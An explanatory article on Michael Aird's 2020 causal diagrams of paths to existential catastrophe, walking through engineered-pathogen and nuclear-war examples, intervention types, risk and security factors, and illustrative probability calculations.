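# Michael Aird's causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe

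## What the 2020 post set out to clarify

Existential risk research studies events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, a large asteroid impact or the loss of control over artificial intelligence. Much of the work deals with how likely such events are and what people could do about them. In *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe*, Michael Aird, Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson (2020) took on the smaller task of drawing the steps that lead from a cause, such as a piece of dangerous research, to an existential catastrophe, and marking which steps each kind of intervention would target.

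The post appeared on 1 March 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of this research is first published. The byline lists Aird, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, but Aird wrote the text in the first person and thanked the other two for helping to develop the ideas. He wrote it for Convergence Analysis, a small research organisation that Shovelain and Kristoffersson founded. The organisation studies how advanced technologies could endanger civilization and looks for ways to reduce the danger, which it calls "strategy research". Aird said this focus was part of the reason he drew the early steps of technological risks in much more detail than those of natural disasters or other human actions.

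In a note at the top of the post, Aird called it "a somewhat novel way of collecting and framing" ideas that were already in circulation or fairly intuitive. He meant it to complement earlier models rather than replace them. The post contains no data or probability estimates, and he warned in a footnote that he had picked his examples to illustrate the method, not to suggest which events or interventions matter most.

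The text of Aird's post uses neither "risk factor" nor "security factor", terms that are common in other writing on existential catastrophe. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of such a catastrophe, and a security factor is one that lowers it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), for example, treats certain already documented effects of AI as risk factors because they may make other known dangers more likely.

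### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Aird adapted his definition of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An existential catastrophe happens if Earth-originating intelligent life dies out prematurely, or if something permanently and drastically destroys "its potential for desirable future development". A world in which people survive but can never again build much of a future would therefore also qualify. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. Aird kept only the part of Bostrom's wording that describes the event, because the last box in his diagrams stands for the catastrophe, not the risk of one.

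Civilizational collapse has a separate box. Aird adapted the definition from the geographer Jared Diamond, changing "over a considerable area" to "across essentially the entire world". It requires a drastic and lasting fall in human population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both. A severe enough breakdown of institutions and trade would therefore count even if the population did not fall, but the complete collapse of a single empire would not.

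The parts of the diagrams that concern recovery depend on keeping these two boxes separate. Even a collapse that kills billions of people is not an existential catastrophe if civilization eventually recovers, but it is one if civilization never does. People living through the first century of a collapse could not be sure which kind it was. Aird concedes that his terms remain "somewhat fuzzy", and he does not specify how many deaths or years make a collapse.

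Bostrom also sorted existential risks into types by how humanity's potential is lost. Several of these types are defined in terms of "technological maturity", roughly the highest level of technological capability a civilization could attain. Aird says which types his diagrams suit best and which he did not design them for.

| Bostrom's type | What happens | Fit with the diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Clear |
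| Unrecovered collapse | Civilization falls and never regains its former level | Clear |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilization recovers, falls again, and goes on doing so | Clear, according to Aird |
| Plateauing | Progress levels off for good, short of maturity | Not designed for it |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in an irreparably bad form | Not designed for it |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them | Not designed for it |

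The types that fit each involve an identifiable disaster, with a time before it and a time after. Recurrent collapse fits slightly awkwardly because it is a cycle, and Aird lists feedback loops among the things the diagrams leave out. To follow repeated collapses, a reader has to go through the same diagram several times and remember that each pass may change the odds of the next.

Other authors draw the boundary differently. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a journal review, formally includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopian outcomes in existential risk, but then uses the term almost as a synonym for extinction risk because extinction is its subject. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints: irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction. It does not measure existential severity by mortality,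 partly because disempowerment can happen gradually and without mass death. Aird's diagram ends in a single box, which is enough for tracing how a disaster unfolds but does not show which of these endpoints a particular path reaches.

The definition is also open to question. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. She asks, for example, whether to define it by what actually happens or by how prospects look beforehand and, if the latter, whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. Suppose a disaster leaves humanity with a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery. Humanity's potential arguably survives, since a good future is still possible, but nearly all of the expected value is gone. Aird's wording refers to potential and does not settle such cases. This ambiguity does little harm in a diagram this coarse,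 but anyone who put a probability on the last box would have to resolve it.

Aird seems to have found the vocabulary troublesome himself, because he came back to it. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, also written for Convergence Analysis, distinguishes existential catastrophe from existential risk, extinction and global catastrophe. Aird had noticed that people sometimes treated related terms as synonyms, so in July 2020 he used overlapping circles in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* to show where the terms coincide.

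### Boxes and arrows

In Aird's diagrams, a box is a step, such as the spread of dangerous information or the collapse of civilization, and an arrow means that one step could lead to another. These diagrams are much looser than causal diagrams in statistics, where boxes are variables, an arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and the diagram as a whole implies claims that data can contradict. Aird's arrows have no equations or probabilities attached, and evidence would change a diagram only if it revealed a missing path or ruled out an existing one.

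More formal tools than Aird's diagrams existed in 2020. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees and influence diagrams to map routes to disaster from AI far more intelligent than humans. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards through the combinations of events that would produce it, recording whether all of them must occur or any one is enough. An influence diagram adds the decisions people could make. The paper's abstract gives no final risk estimate either, but numbers could be added to the model's structure, whereas Aird's arrows show only that one thing may follow another. In December 2020, Aird commented on his own post that he had since learned of fault tree analysis and a related technique, the bowtie method, and thought both could apply to existential risks.

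Aird suggested that readers who wanted numbers treat the diagrams as a first draft. They could split the relevant boxes further, tailor them to one scenario, and then move to Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for calculating with uncertain quantities. In connection with his Convergence work, he also built a database of other people's existential risk estimates, but the diagrams include none of those figures.

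### The sentence that hides its steps

The post starts from a claim one might hear in conversation, that "bioengineering could lead to extinction". Aird objects that the claim is too short to be useful. People who doubt it cannot say which part they doubt, and those who accept it and want to help can see only bioengineering to act on, so they may conclude that the remedy is to stop the research.

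Adding a link or two to the causal chain still leaves out important steps. For example, bioengineering might produce a dangerous new pathogen, which might cause a pandemic. But the pathogen might never infect anyone, and even a terrible pandemic usually leaves most people alive. Aird wants to show each of the events that may or may not happen between the pathogen's creation and human extinction.

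Aird raises two possible consequences as questions. The research may be somewhat less risky than people had thought, if pandemics seldom bring down civilization or if civilization would probably recover. There may also be better places to intervene than the research itself. Changing the norms about what scientists publish might be easier, more neglected by others, or less likely to do damage along the way. He does not answer either question. The diagram shows only that they are worth asking, and answering them would take evidence about pandemics and scientific publishing.

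Describing a path to catastrophe in more steps tends to make the catastrophe look less likely, even when the actual risk is the same, because each step is another point at which the path could fail. The lower estimate is justified only if the catastrophe has to pass through every step. Aird therefore added "direct paths" that skip some steps, and warned that risk estimates which ignore these paths could be "fatally misguided".

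Aird's stated aims follow from the bioengineering example. He wanted to show paths and interventions side by side so that people could think and talk about them more easily, to draw attention to ones that some readers may have neglected, and to give others something to extend, adapt to a particular risk or replace with their own diagrams. He deliberately kept the diagrams abstract. No future event could prove them right or wrong, since they are meant to aid thinking and communication, but they can be judged by whether they help people, for instance two people who disagree.

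### Where two people disagree

Eight days after publication, the commenter adamShimi asked whether the diagrams could be used to compare different positions on one risk, or whether Aird saw them as a summary of all the causal pathways to that risk. Aird thought they could do both, and described several ways people who disagree about engineered pathogens might use them.

Two people might give roughly the same chance that someone will develop a dangerous pathogen but differ on whether anyone would release it, or on whether an outbreak would end in collapse or extinction. Their overall estimates would then differ, and the diagram shows which step they disagree about. Less obviously, they might agree on the overall risk because their disagreements about the steps cancel out. Aird thought this could explain why people with the same level of concern campaign for different interventions.

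The overall probability of a single path is the probability of its first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that the earlier ones have occurred. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that someone develops the pathogen and a 2% chance that existential catastrophe follows if they do. Ben thinks the chances are 5% and 20%. Both therefore put the overall probability at 1%. Now suppose a policy would lower the chance of development by four percentage points. Ana's total would fall only to 0.92%, while Ben's would fall to 0.2%. They could agree on the overall risk from engineered pandemics and still disagree about whether the policy is worth funding.

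adamShimi then asked something harder. Given two diagrams of the same risk by different researchers, how should one compare them? He suggested looking for the first difference along the causal path, and worried that people with clearly stated views could still talk past each other if they could not see where the difference lay.

Aird's reply distinguished disagreement about paths from disagreement about probabilities. A researcher may omit a path that leads from disaster to existential catastrophe without a period of collapse, either because they never considered it or because they thought it too unlikely to draw. A colleague who takes that path seriously will notice the missing arrow, and the two can discuss it. But researchers may also draw identical diagrams and assign very different probabilities to the arrows. Aird acknowledged that drawing alone would not then reveal why they differ,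 so they would have to discuss each step or write a probability beside it.

This concession in the comment thread is important because Ana and Ben would draw the same diagram. They would learn most of what they learn about each other from the numbers. The diagram gives them a shared list of quantities to estimate, which is useful because people who estimate different quantities cannot compare their answers, but a plain list of questions might work nearly as well. Aird also did not take up the suggestion of searching for the first difference, which would have given readers a procedure.

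Aird wrote that telling which of two diagrams is better is "something that this tool alone can't do". He hoped that clearer discussion would help well-informed people to judge. adamShimi said that this answered his question.

### Reception

The post received a small but favorable response. A copy of the forum page shows a score of 51, the site's tally of votes, compared with 81 for Aird's Venn diagrams four months later. One commenter, casebash, thought the diagrams looked "really useful" for getting people to map paths and interventions more carefully. Another, avturchin, had once drawn a causal map of all global risks, beginning with the start of evolution, and found it hard to read because of its tangled connections. He recommended maps of fewer than ten elements. His experience supports Aird's decision to stay abstract. It also suggests that the plan to add detail for each risk could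 produce diagrams complete enough for specialists but too complicated for anyone else to follow.

A mirror of the forum lists fifteen places that link to the post, dated from 2020 to 2023. Seven are comments, three of them under Aird's own running collection of short notes, and two more are copies of one annual review of AI alignment organisations from December 2020. That review assessed several other pieces by Convergence but gave no verdict on the diagrams. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* (2023) lists the post in a footnote as one of several relevant items, without discussing it. These references show that some people thought the post worth pointing to, but none records anyone using the diagrams to analyse a risk or choose an intervention.

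## An engineered pathogen: the steps from research to catastrophe

Aird built his diagrams from the case of an engineered pathogen, a microbe that researchers have deliberately altered or designed. He then removed the biological details to get a chain that could describe any dangerous technology. The chain has six steps: people develop hazardous information, the information spreads, someone implements it, a harmful event occurs, civilization collapses, and an existential catastrophe follows.

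### From the laboratory to the first death

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Aird used "hazardous information" for facts and ideas that could cause or enable harm on a catastrophic scale, and expected most of them to concern emerging technologies. He added in a footnote that false information, and things that are neither true nor false, such as plans and ideologies, would probably have to go through the same steps.

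An information hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if no harm follows. In Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards*, Aird gave the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology that later turns out to be safe. He also advised against calling all biological research an information hazard, and preferred the term "potential information hazard" when there is no specific reason to expect harm.

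Development covers having ideas and making discoveries. For a pathogen, it includes the experiments themselves, because Aird treats an escape from the laboratory as an accident during development. Mirror life is a current example of a danger still at this step. Mirror organisms would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that none exist yet but that scientists might be able to make them in the next 10 to 30 years. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the synthetic biologist John Glass and other experts believe such organisms could threaten life as we know it. Ireland also found that preventing their creation is harder than it sounds. Individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide how far the research should go.

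A scientist might spread information deliberately, by telling one friend or publishing in the mass media, or accidentally, by sending an email to the wrong address. Hackers and eavesdroppers can spread it too. Aird expected scientists, governments and corporations to do most of the developing, spreading and implementing, but he also included bloggers and "DIY biologists".

The kind of information that spreads matters as much as how it spreads. Bostrom distinguishes specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from a general idea that a capable reader could work out alone. A laboratory that withholds the sequence but announces that its experiment worked has still released the idea. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to a danger that is already public helps an attacker choose among many possible weapons. Warnings can have this effect.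 According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

Implementation means using the information in the real world. Stockpiling an engineered pathogen qualifies, even if nobody releases it. This step differs only slightly from development, since the same vial could be a research sample or part of an arsenal, depending on which building it is in. The difference affects which path a leak would follow, because a leak from the arsenal comes after implementation, while a leak from the research laboratory skips it.

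A harmful event begins when someone suffers harm. For a pathogen, this step covers anything from a single death to a pandemic that kills billions.

### After a collapse

Aird draws civilizational collapse as one step, although societies could fall to very different levels and have very different futures. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) divides the aftermath of a catastrophe more finely. Aird named the paper as an influence and pointed in particular to a figure that plots civilization's possible paths as branching lines over time. The lines are only illustrative, and the vertical axis has no label because readers may care about different measures, such as population or economic output.

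In the figure, a catastrophe either causes extinction or leaves survivors at one of two levels, the higher with farming but no industry and the lower with neither. Survivors may then stay at that level, regain what they lost, or suffer a second catastrophe. Some lines end in extinction long after the first catastrophe, while others return to the present level and then rise above it through new technology or the settlement of space.

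If survivors farmed for the rest of human history but never regained industry, that would probably also be an existential catastrophe, because Baum and colleagues consider industry necessary for reaching the higher lines.

A pandemic would leave buildings, tools and libraries intact, whereas a nuclear war would probably destroy cities in the targeted countries. Remote islanders and inland peoples without outside contact might escape the worst of the pandemic. But if the only survivors lived on small islands, they could persist for many generations and still die out through natural disaster, internal conflict or overuse of resources. Baum and colleagues cite estimates of between 150 and 40,000 people for the smallest human population likely to last, although some researchers reject any fixed minimum. Only people who live close enough to have children together count towards the minimum, so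 a few hundred survivors in one valley might have better prospects than several thousand scattered across an ocean.

Baum and colleagues gave agriculture a substantial chance of surviving the catastrophe and a much smaller chance of disappearing for good. Survivors would remember that farming works, could find books about it, and might still have crops far more productive than those of the first farmers. But they would also inherit damaged soils and depleted reserves of phosphorus, a crucial fertilizer. If they did not restore farming quickly, they might have to wait a very long time for a suitable climate.

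Industry seemed less likely to return. It has developed independently only once, in Britain, and historians disagree about which conditions made it possible. A later society would lack the most accessible fossil fuels and metal ores, though it could use hydropower and mine the ruins of cities. Baum and colleagues thought a farming society that had lost industry was about as likely to regain it as to never do so. They drew these judgments as tentative curves without numbers. If the judgments are roughly right, the answer to Aird's question about whether civilization would recover from a collapse is hopeful for farming but much more doubtful for industry.

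### Three direct paths

Each of the three direct paths Aird added to the chain skips a safeguard that might have stopped a disaster on the longer route.

One path runs directly from development to implementation. Aird's example is a group of military scientists who deliberately release the pathogen they developed. They may well have shared their findings too, but the release doesn't depend on anyone else learning how to make the pathogen, so strict publication rules and secure email would not prevent the attack.

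The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and sickened 17, may be a small real example. The US Justice Department said its investigation found that Bruce Ivins planned and carried out the attacks alone. It released its evidence after Ivins had died, so no court tested it (PBS NewsHour, *Government details how anthrax investigation led to Army scientist*). A scientific review committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from. The department replied that its case rested on the whole investigation. If the department was right, the attacker already had the necessary knowledge from his own work.

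On another path, an accident during development causes harm before anyone has spread or implemented anything. The evidence for this path is much better. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Procedural errors by staff accounted for about 69%. The true total is probably higher, because there are no mandatory reporting systems. In 2003 and 2004 the SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. In 2019, Brucella bacteria spread through the air in the Chinese city of Lanzhou and infected laboratory staff and people nearby. The outbreak was associated with expired disinfectant, and by the end of November 2020 the local health commission had reported 10,528 cases.

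These accidents show that laboratory work can lead to a harmful event, and has done so fairly often. They provide little evidence about the later steps, because SARS and Brucella are natural pathogens and neither escape came anywhere near causing a collapse. An estimate of the danger from an engineered pathogen would have to combine the accident record with a separate judgment about how much worse such a microbe could be.

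The last direct path leads from a harmful event to existential catastrophe without a distinct period of collapse. Aird's example is a physics experiment that makes life on Earth impossible. A pathogen would follow this path if it killed everyone quickly. Seed banks and other aids to recovery would then be useless, because there would be no survivors to use them.

A disease would have difficulty causing extinction because it would have to reach people on islands and in forests as well as in cities. Baum and colleagues find it plausible that extinction is hard to bring about unless a single event is decisive. They also expect that advanced biotechnology could produce more severe pathogens than nature does, which would make extinction more likely. Past epidemics are a poor guide to how much weight each consideration deserves.

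### Placing the interventions

Aird then linked types of intervention to the steps they target. An intervention can make a step less likely, or it can change how the step happens so that the next one becomes less likely. For example, better decisions about what to research might stop a risky project. Or they might reduce the number of groups that carry it out, or lead those groups to take more care or work with a less dangerous type of pathogen.

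| Type of intervention | What it targets | Examples from Aird's post |
|---|---|---|
| Information-related prevention | The development and spread of hazardous information | Policies for handling potential hazards, better information security, funding for technologies that reduce risk |
| Research-accident prevention | Accidents during development | Safer laboratories |
| Implementation-related prevention | The intention or ability to use the information | Political changes that make leaders less interested in new weapons, restricted access to equipment |
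| Mitigation | The growth of harm after it has begun | Faster creation of treatments, refuges |
| Recovery | The rebuilding of civilization after a collapse | Refuges, seed banks |

Aird gives publication norms as one example of an intervention that could slow the spread of hazardous information about many risks at once. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that one well-meaning scientist is enough to release a dangerous finding permanently, and that every later citation makes the details easier to find, which is a reason to adopt such norms early. It proposes norms of caution for journalists as well as authors, reviewers and editors.

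Lewis and colleagues would prefer to judge how hazardous the results could be before anyone does the work. Once a paper is ready, a public argument over whether to publish it draws attention to the findings and reveals to attackers which methods experts fear. Scientists also have little reason to withhold their results, since universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 91.6% of countries with at least one laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, have no guidelines for research that others could use to cause harm.

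Secrecy can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize, and who withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. This severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. Withholding the sequence, an intervention aimed at the spreading step, had therefore made mitigation harder and delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it seemed. Aird's diagrams leave out such side effects because each intervention has an arrow only to the step it is meant to improve.

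Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend asking how much a piece of information would help defenders and attackers, then disclosing it in the way that most favours defenders. Sometimes that means telling only some people, or telling them sooner. Once the information is widely available, trying to contain it achieves little. Prevention then depends mainly on who can obtain the equipment and who wants to use it.

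### Where prevention ends

In Aird's scheme, a single death is enough to count as a harmful event, so prevention ends very early. Aird classes the rapid creation of treatments as mitigation because it might keep an outbreak from becoming a pandemic but would be unlikely to save the first victims. The same reasoning applies to a vaccine that scientists develop during an outbreak, although people would ordinarily say that such a vaccine had prevented a pandemic.

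A vaccine given before any attack is harder to classify. If it protected the first people exposed, no harmful event would occur, so it would count as prevention. But it would not fit any of Aird's three subtypes well, because it does not change the attackers' information, intentions or equipment. Aird was illustrating the categories and did not present them as complete, but anyone using them as a checklist for pandemic preparedness could miss this kind of protection.

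Refuges, protected places where people could survive a global catastrophe, count as both mitigation and recovery. They are mitigation insofar as they keep enough people, knowledge and organisation intact to avoid a collapse. If a collapse happens anyway, the same people and supplies improve the odds of rebuilding. Refuges could also help on the direct path to extinction, provided the disease did not get inside. Baum and colleagues suggest that roughly 100 to 500 people might be enough for a lasting population in a favourable environment such as a purpose-built refuge.

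Seed banks count only as a recovery measure, because they would probably become useful some time after the disaster ended. Some modern crop varieties may yield little without modern farming, so Baum and colleagues recommend preserving heirloom species, older varieties that still produce much more than ancient crops did. But after a pandemic, seeds might not be the main shortage, since the disease would kill farm workers while leaving fields and stores intact. Seed banks would also not directly help restore industry, the part of recovery that Baum and colleagues think more likely to fail.

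In a footnote, Aird says he considered replacing the harmful event with a "global catastrophe", or showing both as separate steps, and that this could be more useful for some purposes. If global catastrophe were the step, fast treatments that contained an outbreak would count as prevention. Showing both would suit the pathogen case best, because it would separate the first infections from the pandemic. The version Aird chose puts both in a single box, although much of public health work takes place between them.

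## Nuclear war: shared later steps, risk factors and security factors

Nine countries already have nuclear weapons, so a nuclear war could begin without a new discovery. A causal chain that starts with the development of hazardous information misses most of what matters, such as disputes between states, false alarms and decisions to launch. The full diagram in Aird's post for Convergence Analysis therefore includes "other risky human actions" and natural events as starting points, alongside technological development.

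Aird's example of a risky human action is a nuclear war in which advanced technology, such as AI that influences launch decisions, plays no important part. He concedes in a footnote that even this war might fit the earlier chain, because people first had to develop and spread information about nuclear weapons. He gave it a separate starting point because it seemed fairly different from the dangers of new technologies.

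All the starting points lead to a harmful event, and the steps after that are the same as for a pathogen. Prevention has to differ by origin, since safer laboratories would not stop a false alarm at a missile base. In the full diagram, Aird therefore no longer splits prevention into three subtypes. The same mitigation and recovery measures can often work for several origins, and his main example is refuges.

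Aird places the start of a nuclear war's harm at the first nuclear explosion in an inhabited area, so talks that end a war after the loss of one city would count as mitigation. The boundary is less clear if the war begins with conventional weapons, because people are already dying before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. Taken literally, his definition would then also count keeping the war non-nuclear as mitigation, although most people would call that preventing a nuclear war.

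### Two nuclear wars and an asteroid

How much the later steps of different disasters have in common depends on how each disaster kills people and what it leaves behind. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which influenced Aird's post, classifies extinction risks by how they start, how they reach a global scale and how they wipe out humanity. Four of its examples show why a disaster's name is a poor guide to its later steps.

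| Scenario | Start | Growth to global scale | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm triggers a nuclear war, then nuclear winter | Accident | A few people set off enormous damage | People can no longer grow enough food |
| A conventional war escalates into a nuclear war | Conflict | A few people set off enormous damage | Civilization never recovers, and a later disaster kills the survivors |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural event | The damage is global almost at once | People can no longer grow enough food |
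| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | Malice | The disease spreads in many small steps | People carry it everywhere |

The false-alarm war causes a nuclear winter, in which smoke cools the climate and harvests fail. It therefore ends much as the asteroid strike does, and secure food production would help in both cases. Survivors of the escalating war can still feed themselves, but they lack the technology to avoid a later disaster, so help with rebuilding would benefit them more than secure food production.

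Self-sufficient shelters could help against both a pandemic and failed harvests, which supports Aird's choice of example. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also cite an argument that extra shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some of the same protection.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending the species. A risk has to get past all three, so its probability of causing extinction in a given period is

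p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe of this kind leads to extinction.

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 2%, so p is 0.2%. Cutting c by ten percentage points or e by one would lower p to 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which probability they could halve the most times with the resources they have. A probability near 100% is usually a bad target. For example, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

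Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for funding all three layers because of diminishing returns. Once funders have made the cheapest improvements to one layer, the next improvement may cost less in another. Aird quoted this argument to support spreading substantial resources across the steps of his diagram. His quotation stops just before an important condition, that the budget may run out before the other layers become equally good value. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defence in depth tends to be best only when total spending is fairly large, so a small foundation might do better to pick one layer.

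They also warn that they have ignored interactions between layers and between risks. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic strengthen the response but might slow research on a treatment that would stop the disease from being fatal. The same restrictions might also happen to make a terrorist attack harder.

The three layers resemble Aird's prevention, mitigation and recovery, but the boundaries differ. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class keeping people fed through a nuclear winter as resilience, because the catastrophe is already global, while Aird classes it as mitigation as long as civilization has not collapsed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also calculate only the probability of extinction. If a society survived for a million years but never recovered from collapse, that would be an existential catastrophe in Aird's diagram but would not add to that probability.

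In the three-layer model, the total risk is a single product of probabilities, because every extinction has to pass all three layers, even if one offers almost no protection. Aird's diagram allows a disaster to skip collapse, so the total risk is the sum of the risks from each route.

### What a direct path does to the numbers

The numbers in this example are again invented. Suppose a harmful event has a 10% probability. Of such events, 1% lead directly to existential catastrophe and 5% lead to civilizational collapse, and 20% of collapses are unrecovered. The risk of existential catastrophe is then

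0.1 × (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.002, or 0.2%.

Half of this risk comes from the direct path and half from unrecovered collapse.

| Change to the example | New risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the probability of the harmful event, to 5% | 0.10% | One half |
| Halve the share that leads directly to existential catastrophe, to 0.5% | 0.15% | One quarter |
| Halve the share that leads to collapse, to 2.5% | 0.15% | One quarter |
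| Halve the share of collapses that are unrecovered, to 10% | 0.15% | One quarter |

Even if every collapse ended in recovery, the risk would fall only to 0.1%, the same as if the probability of the harmful event were halved. Mitigation can reduce the risk as much as prevention if it works on both routes, for instance if refuges halve both the share of events that lead directly to existential catastrophe and the share that lead to collapse. These comparisons don't determine where money is best spent, because halving the probability of a war may cost far more than halving the share of collapses that don't end in recovery.

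Deterrence adds a complication particular to nuclear war. In *Intermediate goals for reducing risks from nuclear weapons*, a 2023 blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Aird and Will Aldred warn that limiting the likely harm of a nuclear war could weaken deterrence and so make war more likely. In the invented example, halving the share of wars that lead to collapse would lower the risk from 0.2% to 0.15%. If the same measure made war a third more likely, the risk would return to 0.2%.

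Estimates of the risk from nuclear war disagree mainly about what happens after it starts. Aird and Aldred put the chance of a nuclear conflict at roughly 1% a year, or about 25% by 2050. They think even a severe one would be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, but still consider nuclear war one of the largest sources of existential risk. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the direct risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next hundred years. That figure leaves out the lasting damage a nuclear war could do by making other catastrophes more likely.

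### Conditions that act on many paths

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call events or conditions "underlying risk factors" if they weaken the defences against many kinds of extinction risk, even if they could not cause extinction themselves. For example, a regional war that never spreads may still hinder global cooperation. Growing specialisation and dependence on trade may also gradually reduce humanity's resilience without any conspicuous event.

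A catastrophe can also be a risk factor for another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on an airport runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted flights to this one, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a broader definition in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, he defines risk factors as whatever makes an existential catastrophe more likely, and security factors as whatever makes one less likely. This covers permanent ruin as well as extinction. It also includes the direct causes of a catastrophe, which people do not usually call risk factors.

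Aird defined risk and security factors more narrowly in *Politics, Policy, and Security from a Broad Longtermist Perspective* (2021), a draft research agenda he wrote alone for Rethink Priorities. He said it did not necessarily represent anyone else's views. In the agenda, these factors make existential catastrophes more or less likely "without themselves directly causing or preventing" them. He suggested economic stagnation and war as possible risk factors, and stronger or more widespread democracy as a possible security factor. He listed nuclear war among the possible direct causes.

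Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, compared war between great powers to tobacco, which is a risk factor for several fatal diseases. One can ask how many people die of lung cancer, or how many fewer people would die, from all causes, if nobody smoked.

Ord answered the second kind of question for great-power war. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six and guessed that a tenth of it was due to such wars, so removing them would lower the total by about 1.7 percentage points. Part of that reduction would be lower risk from engineered pathogens, AI and other dangers, which have their own estimates. Adding Ord's figure to those estimates would therefore count some of the risk twice.

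Stephen Clare reached a similar figure in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022). He broke the risk into chains of conditional probabilities and estimated a 1% to 2% chance that great-power war causes an existential disaster this century. More than 99% of the modelled risk came from future weapons, rather than from nuclear winter or a second disaster striking weakened survivors.

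Clare noted that his result agreed with Ord's, but the agreement is weak support for either figure. He expected some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research. He also left out the effects of international tension short of war because he was too unsure of them to give numbers. Several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model, partly because it lacked feedback loops, such as new weapons making countries more hostile to each other. Aird acknowledged that his diagrams have the same limitation.

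### A step on one path, a factor in others

War can therefore appear in the analysis twice. A nuclear war is a harmful event on its own path to catastrophe, and war, or the fear of it, can also change the probabilities on the path of an engineered pathogen.

Suppose the invented numbers above describe a pathogen in peacetime. A war then leads governments to start weapons programmes, which raises the probability of a harmful event from 10% to 15%. Countries that are fighting each other cannot coordinate their response, so the share of events that lead to collapse rises from 5% to 7.5%. Damaged industry makes rebuilding harder, and the share of collapses that are unrecovered rises from 20% to 24%. The share that leads directly to existential catastrophe stays at 1%. The risk is now

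0.15 × (0.01 + 0.075 × 0.24) = 0.0042, or 0.42%.

The total risk has more than doubled, even though no single probability has risen by more than half, because the increases multiply along the route through collapse. A lasting peace that reversed these increases would be a security factor and would bring the risk back to 0.2%.

The Cold War provides some evidence that tension can act on several paths at once. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union continued to develop biological weapons for decades after signing the 1972 treaty banning them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Tension also made mistakes more dangerous. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, an American reconnaissance pilot strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Both sides sent up fighters, and the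 American ones carried nuclear weapons. The pilot turned back before the fighters met.

The effect could also be beneficial. Clare suggests that tense relations might speed up the development of defensive technologies, or lead countries to adopt different policies so that they do not all make the same mistake. Aird's agenda includes the possibility that a war could warn people and motivate them to reduce other risks. Both treat the size of these effects as an open question.

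The interventions in Aird's 2020 diagrams are actions aimed at particular steps, such as improving a laboratory or building a refuge, whereas risk and security factors are conditions that can affect many steps on many paths, whether or not anyone intends them to. An action can also change a factor, as when diplomats ease tension between great powers. The full diagram has no good place for such work, because it would need arrows to the development of weapons, the outbreak of war, the response to a pandemic and much else, and Aird deliberately left out interactions between risks.

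Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether extra money does more good against a specific risk, a group of risks or an underlying factor. Aird's agenda is also cautious about the right balance. He thought that longtermists, people who give special weight to the far future, were concentrating on a few specific causes of catastrophe and had neglected the factors. This neglect, rather than any greater importance, was his main argument for working on factors.

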